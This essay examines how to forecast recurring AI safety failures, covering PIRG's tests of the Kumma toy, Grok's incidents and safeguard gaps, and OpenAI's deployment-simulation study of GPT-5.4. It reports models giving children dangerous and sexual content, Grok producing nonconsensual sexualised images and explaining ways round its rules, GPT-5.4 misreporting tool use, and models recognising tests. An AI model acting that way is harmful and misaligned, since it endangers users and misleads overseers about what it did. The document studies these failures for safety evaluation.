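Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker and microphone inside, connected over the internet to a commercial language model. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought it and three other AI toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The report describes results for Kumma and two of the others, because the fourth could not stay connected.

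In its default setting, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When they switched it to a model from Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches were for grown-ups. In short exchanges about sex or drugs, it usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. Its worst replies came when it was running on GPT-4o, in conversations that lasted between ten minutes and an hour. It explained sexual fetishes in detail and raised sexual topics that the researchers had not mentioned.

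The other two toys stayed within firmer limits. One of them, Miko 3, retained almost nothing from one question to the next, so conversations had little chance to escalate. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

A forecast based on short conversations can therefore be badly wrong for long ones. Suppose a toy fails on 0.01% of its first 50 replies in a conversation and on 1% of later replies. Testers who stopped at 50 replies would measure 0.01% and calculate a 1.5% chance of at least one failure in a 150-reply conversation. The true chance would be about 64%. Forecasts for Luda's heaviest users could be wrong in the same way if its replies also got worse as conversations went on.

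Murray and colleagues gave no failure rate. They presented the replies as a sample and noted that the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions. Their conversations were also not typical of children's, because the researchers deliberately raised sexual subjects and accepted that a child was unlikely to ask as they did. The tests prove that Kumma could fail in this way and suggest that causing the failure took little skill, but they cannot show how often it happened when children used the toy. Scatter Lab measured how often Luda's replies were unsafe but did not report which kinds of harm they involved.

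### A week off sale

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that FoloToy first planned to withdraw only Kumma, but then suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit of the whole range. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models for breaking its rules on protecting minors. By 25 November Kumma was returning to sale after what FoloToy called "a full week" of review and testing. R.J. Cross, a co-author of the report, told Landymore in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids* that a week seemed rather short, but that the real question was whether the toys now performed better.

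A week was long enough for FoloToy to put a useful limit on how often the bear fails. Ten testers, each talking to the bear for 30 hours, could have held 300 one-hour conversations. If none had failed, FoloToy could have reported with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such conversations fail. Parents might not have found that good enough, but they could have compared it with another toymaker's figure.

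FoloToy instead announced three steps: an internal audit, stronger content moderation and child-safety safeguards, and new safety rules delivered through its cloud system. It did not publish the number or length of its test conversations, the failures it found, the standard the toys had to meet or the name of any outside auditor. In a later post, *Building AI Toys for Families*, the company added that customers could not switch off the new protections and that no AI system for toys is ever "finished". It also described the prompts that had caused trouble as edge cases, which implies that children rarely say such things, but it gave no figures to support this. Checking the claim would require records of children's real conversations, which would create a privacy problem.

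FoloToy did not make clear which model the returning bear used either. Its website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to Malay Mail (2025). However, Landymore found in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the portal where customers choose a model offered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. Kumma might have improved because of a new model, better filters, or both. Anyone who states a failure rate for a toy like this has to name the model, or cover every model that the customer can select, because FoloToy can change the bear's replies remotely.

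### What PIRG's retest adds

PIRG retested Kumma after the relaunch and reported on 12 December that the bear no longer taught children how to light matches or explained sexual fetishes (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). FoloToy quoted PIRG's description of the bear as "better behaved" and called the result "meaningful external validation".

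The retest is better evidence than FoloToy's own description, since PIRG had no interest in clearing the toy and knew what had made it fail. Its strength depends on the number of attempts, which neither Harding nor FoloToy gives. Suppose PIRG held ten conversations of the kind that used to go wrong, and all ten were clean. If the old Kumma had failed half the time, an unchanged bear would have had only about a one in 1,000 chance of passing all ten, so PIRG could be confident that the bear had improved. But a failure rate as high as 26% would still fit the result at 95% confidence, so PIRG would need many more clean conversations to show that the failure had become rare.

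In the same round of tests, PIRG filmed another toy, the Smart AI Bunny, discussing the meaning of "kink" and seeming to encourage the subject. Its maker, Alilo, advertises it as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and was investigating whether the company was using its models. FoloToy could at best estimate the chance that its own toys would fail again. An estimate for all toys that use OpenAI's models would have to come from OpenAI, which did not know whether the Bunny was one of them.

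## Grok: new failures after announced fixes

PIRG retested one toy after one fix. Outsiders have been able to see what followed a series of explanations and fixes for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X and also has an app and a website. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence that October, after most of the events described here.

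### Replies about race and politics in 2025

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the standing text the model receives before every conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had acted on their own initiative.

On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, into answers about other subjects. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI gave the same cause as in February, an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo. Gonzales reported three fixes: xAI would publish its system prompts, review code changes more rigorously and monitor Grok around the clock. In the same week, Grok questioned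 the number of people murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI did not clarify whether the same modification was responsible.

On 8 July, 55 days after the May modification, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. It said obsolete code had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. xAI removed the code and reorganised the whole system. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had also added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The company deleted the line after the Hitler posts and restored it on 15 July.

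The fixes xAI announced in May were designed to stop an employee from changing Grok without permission. They offered little protection against changes that the company made deliberately. Publishing the prompts let outsiders read the new line but didn't stop it from taking effect. If the round-the-clock monitoring was running by July, xAI still took 16 hours to end the faulty update.

The next episode is hard to classify. On 11 August, X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour, according to users cited by Gizmodo (2025). AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that nobody gave an official explanation and that Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error". Grok's replies to users gave different causes, including statements about Gaza, technical bugs and X's rules on hateful conduct, and one reply denied the suspension. These replies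 are not evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any information about what X's staff did. Without a stated cause or fix, outsiders had nothing to check afterwards.

### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of other people, mostly women, so that they appeared nearly undressed. Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 of Grok's images between 25 December and 1 January. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok posted about three million sexualised images in the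 11 days from 29 December, more than 20,000 of which appeared to show children. The total works out at about 190 images a minute.

xAI called the episode "isolated" and blamed "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Musk blamed users' requests and occasional "adversarial hacking" of prompts, as TechYes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026) reports. Neither "isolated" nor "hacking" fits the evidence well. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, and three million images are not an isolated lapse.

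EU law requires very large platforms to report on the dangers their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had submitted three annual reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" but gave no probability, so nobody could score the rating. Even a precise probability would have been of little use, because X left out the chatbot that later produced the images.

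xAI restricted the feature in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, though Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that anyone could still use the standalone app without paying. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reports that this applied to subscribers too. X also blocked all users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

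### Tests after the restrictions

The number of these images on X did fall. On 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images that AI Forensics sampled from the Grok account showed people in minimal clothing, compared with about half two weeks earlier. It is difficult to tell how much of this fall came from the new block, because the sample dates from the day before the announcement and the day itself, although Grok had begun to reject some common wordings by then. Verified users had also gone from 22% of images before the subscriber rule to virtually all of them afterwards, and this change in who was using Grok could also have lowered the share of harmful images.

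Reuters tested the safeguard more directly. Nine of its reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show them in sexualised or humiliating poses. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that 45 of 55 prompts worked (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, 29 of 43 prompts worked (67%).

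Reuters could not tell whether xAI had improved anything between the two batches. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the second batch alone runs from about 53% to 80%. Some prompts may also have failed for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Across the two batches, 24 prompts produced no sexualised image of the person, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the others, it sometimes gave no reply, a generic error or a picture of someone else. Counting all 24 as refusals would overstate how well the safeguards worked.

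The 67% figure estimates Grok's failure rate for one kind of request, not for all its traffic, because the reporters chose their prompts to find failures. At that rate, five such prompts would have exposed the fault more than 99% of the time, so xAI could have found it in a few minutes. The reporters also tried identical or nearly identical prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and none produced an image, so refusing these requests was clearly possible with the technology of the time.

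The January measures failed partly because they covered only some versions of the original problem. The first still let paying subscribers make the images. The second was announced for the Grok account on X, and TechYes reported that journalists still produced revealing images of a person that evening with a free account on the Grok app. On 19 January, AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Its researchers told Euronews (2026) that users could avoid the restrictions by using Grok's website or Grok Imagine, Grok's image and video tool. Grok Imagine's "spicy mode" permits adult content, so many of those conversations may not have broken xAI's rules. But they also included sexual deepfakes of politicians and images of people the researchers suspected were minors.

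A patch that covers only one product can reduce the total number of harmful images much less than it reduces the number on that product. If 60% of harmful images come from X and the rest from the app, a patch that stops 90% of those on X and none in the app reduces the total by 54%. The reduction is even smaller if people blocked on X switch to the app. A firm that tests a patch only with the original request, on the original product, will miss both problems. It needs to test other wordings, account types, countries and products, and report the results for each separately.

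Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on Grok's platform, though researchers thought filters had reduced the number of "undressed" pictures of real people. Some of the images may have been old, so their presence is weaker evidence of recurrence than a new test would be. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reported that by October the company had stopped UK users of the standalone chatbot from viewing, generating or sharing pornography.

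On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, alleging that they harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia's investigators reported that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes gave users instructions for getting round them. These are allegations, and the company says it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse.

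### What regulators required before restoring access

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within about three weeks. The Philippines restored access on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia followed on 23 January after X agreed to safety measures, and the Malaysian regulator promised close monitoring, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

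Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would conditionally restore access to Grok. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) reports that X gave the ministry a written commitment covering stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents. A ministry official called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervisory process", as quoted in BABL AI's *Indonesia Restores Grok Access Under Strict Oversight After X Commits to Compliance*. The ministry also said it would test X's claims and could suspend Grok again, according to Business Today (2026).

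None of these reported conditions included a maximum failure rate or a number of test prompts. Reuters ran its second batch after the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access, and two thirds of the prompts still worked. Grok may have behaved differently in those countries, because the reporters were in the US and the UK and X's restrictions varied by location, but the regulators could have run the same test locally in an afternoon.

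Ofcom, Britain's regulator, reports that X agreed to review suspected illegal hate and terror posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X sends quarterly figures, which Ofcom compares with its own tests. Ofcom's October 2026 update gives no equivalent target for Grok's images, and the regulator had not yet decided whether X had broken the law over them. The targets for hate and terror posts measure how quickly X reviews them, not how often harm occurs, but the same method of a stated number, regular data and an outside check would work for a failure rate.

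### Three meanings of "the same failure"

xAI could truthfully have said in July 2025 that the "white genocide" replies had not returned. A critic could have answered, just as truthfully, that Grok was spreading racist propaganda again after less than eight weeks. They would have been using different failure classes. "The same failure" can mean the same output, the same cause or the same kind of harm, and the table classifies each episode in all three ways.

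| Episode | Same output as earlier? | Same cause as earlier? | Same kind of harm as earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | No | Yes, an unauthorised prompt change as in February | Yes, slanted political answers |
| Praise of Hitler, July 2025 | No | No, by xAI's account | Yes, racist propaganda |
| Suspension, August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026 | No | No | No |
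| Sexualised images after the 14 January block | Yes | Probably, gaps in safeguards | Yes |

The answers in the cause column depend on how broadly one describes the cause and whom one believes. xAI blamed a rogue edit in May and obsolete code in July, which are different faults. Czopek thinks Grok's instructions and the material it draws on probably contributed to the July posts. On that view, May and July share a cause, because both followed changes to the instructions. Outsiders can't settle this without access to xAI's records, so a firm that defines recurrence by cause gets to decide whether its own forecast was right.

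A repeat defined by output is much easier to check, since anyone can compare a new reply with an old one, but a narrow definition makes it too easy for the firm to succeed. Under a narrow definition, a chatbot that stops praising Hitler and starts praising another mass murderer has not repeated its failure. A definition based on harm avoids this problem and is closest to what the people affected care about, but it can be too broad. If the harm is "degrading content about people", even the December images repeat the July failure, and recurrence at Grok's scale is practically certain. A more useful definition is between the two, such as "a sexualised image of a real person who has not consented, from any Grok product". It covers the app as well as X, and Reuters could test it with 43 prompts.

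### Using xAI's record as a starting probability

Estimating the probability of recurrence from a clean test requires a prior, and a firm's record of earlier fixes seems a natural place to find one. xAI stated a cause for four of Grok's failures, in February, May and July 2025 and January 2026. If August 2025 is counted as no recurrence, a failure of the same class appeared within three months of one of the four explanations when failures are classed by output, two when classed by cause, and three when classed by kind of harm.

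The beta-binomial model turns such counts into a probability. It starts with a Beta(a, b) distribution over the unknown chance that a fix will fail, in which a and b act like imaginary earlier failures and successes. After k recurrences in m cases, the probability that the next fix fails is

(a + k) / (a + b + m)

With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), the probability of a recurrence after the next fix is 2/6, or 33%, by output, 50% by cause and 67% by kind of harm. By output, the chance that at least one of the next three fixes fails is 1 − (4/6 × 5/7 × 6/8), or 64%. The fractions in parentheses rise because each successful fix would be evidence that xAI's fixes tend to work.

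Four cases are far too few to make these percentages reliable. Even in the simplest reading, by output, the 95% credible interval for the chance that a fix fails runs from 5% to 72%. The estimate by kind of harm also depends on whether the August posts were hateful, which is uncertain. If they were, the count becomes four out of four and the estimate rises from 67% to 83%.

The cases aren't independent either. The same company ran Grok throughout and repeatedly changed the chatbot's instructions in response to complaints about its politics. Three related failures provide less information than three unrelated ones, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

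Publicity probably distorts the record more than anything else. Newspapers report spectacular failures and their return, but not the faults that engineers remove for good. If xAI also made 40 unpublicised fixes and none of them failed, the estimate by output would fall from 33% to about 4%. The estimate can also be too low, because nine reporters went looking for the sexualised images after the January fix, and nobody is known to have tested the earlier fixes as thoroughly. Only xAI can supply the full list of fixes, including those that failed without anyone outside the company noticing.

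Model changes further weaken this record as evidence. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had reached Grok 4.7 by September 2026, and a separate model generates images. Three of the four cases concern text, so they are poor guides to the next fix for images. They may still show how carefully xAI tests its changes, since its testing practices can stay the same when the model changes.

For a common failure, a short test soon outweighs a poorly supported starting probability. If a failed fix would leave two thirds of such prompts still producing the failure, as in the second Reuters batch, and a successful fix would leave none, three clean attempts reduce the probability that the fix has failed from the estimated 33% to about 2%. Ten reduce it to less than one in 100,000. Starting from 67%, three clean attempts would reduce it to about 7%. But a patch may work only partly, and ten prompts would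 usually miss a remaining failure rate of 1%.

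## OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave

OpenAI has a more useful kind of record than xAI's series of fixes, because it forecast how often a new model would misbehave before measuring how often it did. In spring 2026 it forecast 20 failure rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a ChatGPT model that works through a problem in writing before it replies. Fifteen forecasts came within a factor of two of the observed rate. The worst, for a failure OpenAI already knew about, was 21 times too low.

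### How deployment simulation works

Many safety tests use questions that testers chose because they were difficult, so the results say little about how often a model will fail in ordinary use. The replay method that Williams and colleagues use, which they call deployment simulation, is meant to avoid this. It works as follows:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
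2. They remove the older model's reply and everything after it.
3. The new model writes its own reply to the message.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track, and the researchers add any important ones to their list.
5. For each category on the list, they freeze the instructions for a grader model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast failure rate.
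6. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's replies to real users and compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax return. The simulation might keep the first two questions and GPT-5.2's answers, then have GPT-5.4 answer the third. The conversations can be long, but the older model wrote every reply except the last. The simulation could therefore miss a new model's tendency to lead conversations somewhere harmful over many replies, as Kumma did. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

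Using the same graders before and after the release makes the comparison fair but hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 10 harmless replies in every 100,000, it adds 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the outcome, which can still match perfectly. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but the study forecasts how often they will flag a reply, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

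### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover dishonesty, such as inventing web search results.

The researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from OpenAI's staff, ChatGPT Enterprise customers and users of the coding tool Codex. They also left out API traffic, which comes from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so a forecast from this study would not apply to a toy like Kumma, even if it ran on the same model.

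Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before GPT-5.4's release. However, they counted outcomes from 12 to 26 March and say this period began seven days after the release, which implies a release date of 5 March. A time-zone difference might explain the discrepancy. It matters little, because they still registered the forecasts several days before the first conversation they counted.

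The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, without changing the categories, the measurement period or the scoring rule. People had been using GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks by then, but the team says it didn't look at the outcomes until the next day. If that is accurate, which outsiders can't check, the forecasts are protected against hindsight. A firm deciding whether to relaunch a model would need its forecast before the relaunch, so it couldn't wait for six weeks of use while it improved its simulation.

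### Which forecasts came close

The table lists nine of the 20 categories, with forecast and observed rates per 100,000 replies. The last column is the larger rate divided by the smaller.

| Failure class | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
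| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools. GPT-5.4 did this about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. But of the 11 forecasts for forbidden content, eight were too low and only two were too high, so a firm that relied on them would usually have expected less harm than it got.

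Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and a forecaster only needs to know roughly which ones are common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for a prediction that the rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

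Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's regular set of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, which covers only nine of the categories. Over the three releases, the rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it gave no direction because no model had failed any of the prompts.

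Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. With smaller changes included, each method was right in seven of nine categories for GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* makes the evidence sound stronger by reporting the 92% success rate without mentioning that most of it comes from releases whose outcomes were already known, or that the method failed its main registered test.

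### How the forecasts scored against the old rates

That main test asked whether the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than the assumption that they would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues scored both with the binomial negative log-likelihood. If a grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Each flagged reply adds −ln p to the score, which is large when the forecast rate p is very low. Each clean reply adds −ln(1 − p), which is tiny for small p. The total is lowest when p equals the observed rate K/N, so a lower score is better. The score equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed count under the forecast, plus a constant that is the same for every forecast.

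For calculator hacking, 100,000 replies contained about 35 failures. A perfect forecast would score about 315 points, and lower scores are better. The simulation's forecast of 1.7 failures per 100,000 replies scores about 74 points more than that, and GPT-5.2's old rate of 11.0 scores about 17 more. The old rate is therefore the better forecast by 57 points, although it was too low by a factor of three.

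The score gives most weight to common failures. The simulation's forecast for extremism was 3.5 times too low, but this worsened the score by only about 2.5 points per 100,000 replies. The forecast for harassment was just 1.7 times too low, yet it worsened the score by about 8 points. Someone who considers extremist propaganda much worse than harassment would need to weight the categories by severity, which the registered test doesn't do.

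To compare the two methods, Williams and colleagues averaged the difference between the methods' scores across categories and ran a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so the test recalculates the average for every possible combination of signs, about a million in all. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual average did. This p-value of 0.66 does not support the claim that the simulation is better.

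Three categories largely decided the result. Per 100,000 replies, the simulation gained 97 points on lying about tools, but lost 100 on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking. Gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. Better handling of one category could reverse the result, so the test is a weak guide to the next release.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the simulation's accuracy with that of the old rates only for the first group. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that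 the old rates will look bad. The result still suggests a use for the method, since a firm most needs to know about large increases. To benefit from it, the firm would have to show that it can tell real warnings from false ones in advance.

Comparing rates with Challenging Prompts is more favourable to the simulation but harder to interpret. Those prompts are deliberately difficult, so the researchers had to convert test scores into real-world rates. For each category they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the results of the three earlier models, and a line through three points can easily mislead. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

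The p-value for this comparison was 0.13 with the forecasts registered in March and 0.006 with those registered in April. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in its calculation of the Challenging Prompts rates, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. This corresponds to 24 of the 512 possible sign combinations, and two more would have put it above the usual limit of 5%. Williams and colleagues therefore say that the result should not count as confirmatory. They also found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look less accurate as forecasts than they were. Correcting this error helped raise the p-value of the main test from 0.20 to 0.66.

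### Calculator hacking, a known failure that became more common

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was that model's most common form of misaligned behaviour. In GPT-5.2, OpenAI's graders found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

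This is the closest the study comes to testing a forecast of recurrence. OpenAI had a name for the failure, a grader for it and data from two earlier models, but still forecast the wrong direction of change. At the forecast rate, a user who received 1,000 replies would have had a 1.7% chance of encountering the failure at least once, compared with about 30% at the observed rate. Over a million replies, both rates make recurrence practically certain. The forecast would have correctly predicted that the failure would occur again somewhere, but greatly underestimated how many people it would affect.

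To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages from its own conversations with users. They could then split each error into two parts:

forecast ÷ observed = (simulated on old conversations ÷ simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations ÷ observed)

The first factor measures traffic shift, because the model and the simulation stay the same and only the conversations change. It also includes the effect of having GPT-5.2's earlier replies in the conversation instead of GPT-5.4's. The second factor compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures how closely the simulation matches the live product. The two factors can partly cancel out if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

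Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation reproduced the live product poorly. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation must therefore have been wrong by a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on how the model uses a browser, which is hard to imitate.

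This is encouraging, because a firm can improve its simulation but can't control what people will ask. It can also check for this kind of error before a release. OpenAI could have simulated GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.2's own conversations and checked whether calculator hacking appeared at the known rate of 11.0. If it hadn't, OpenAI would have had little reason to trust a low forecast for GPT-5.4. The check wouldn't catch every error, because a new model may use tools in ways that expose faults in the simulation that the old model didn't.

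Traffic shift was smaller in this study, but even a single model's rates were unstable. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those periods, so changing traffic may not be the only cause. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

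### How rare a new failure the audit could find

A grader can only count failures that somebody has already described. Williams and colleagues therefore separately predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT above a certain rate. They audited about 700,000 real conversations after the release to check this prediction.

They assumed that the audit would always notice a new kind of failure that occurred at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any that was common enough to matter, which they divided equally among the 10 kinds, leaving 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the lowest rate θ at which a failure has at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times in 700,000 replies.

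For rare events, the number of cases closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean 700,000 × θ. The chance of nine or fewer cases falls to 0.5% when the mean is 20, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or about one in 35,000. The audit found no new kind of failure, so under these assumptions the researchers could rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurred more often than that.

The result depends heavily on how many cases the audit is assumed to need to detect a problem. If it needed 20 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about one in 21,000. The only evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues accept that one fairly common failure is limited evidence. Finding a model's most common problem doesn't show that the audit would detect 10 odd replies among 700,000.

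A firm would also have less data before a release. With 200,000 simulated replies, the same calculation gives a threshold of one in 10,000. A new failure just below that rate could escape the audit and then occur almost 100 times in the first million replies. Even for failures it has already described, OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure rates below about one in 200,000 messages, so estimating rarer ones takes other methods.

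### Whether the model could tell that it was in a simulation

Williams and colleagues used three measures to check for evaluation awareness, comparing GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with traditional tests. The traditional tests included coding problems, a mathematics exam and scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
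|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classified the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned that OpenAI was testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considered how someone would grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The range for traditional tests in the second row covers only alignment tests, which check whether the model follows its developer's intentions. In ability tests, the model never mentioned an alignment test.

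The simulated conversations look much more like real use than the traditional tests do. On all three measures, the model showed slightly less awareness of being tested in the simulation than in real use, so there is no sign that replaying old conversations revealed the test to the model. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

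The measures have different weaknesses. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the finished conversation and judged whether it was a test. This shows whether a model can spot a test when asked, and many tests were easy to spot because of their format, such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model suspected a test while replying. The other two measures come closer to showing this, but they would miss a suspicion that affected the reply without appearing in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies.

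These results also come from chat. Codex can edit files and use other programs, and running an unreleased model this way on live systems would risk the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a model shown pairs of real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. When the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other records, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

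### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so the researchers also tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats published. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the higher failure rate about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

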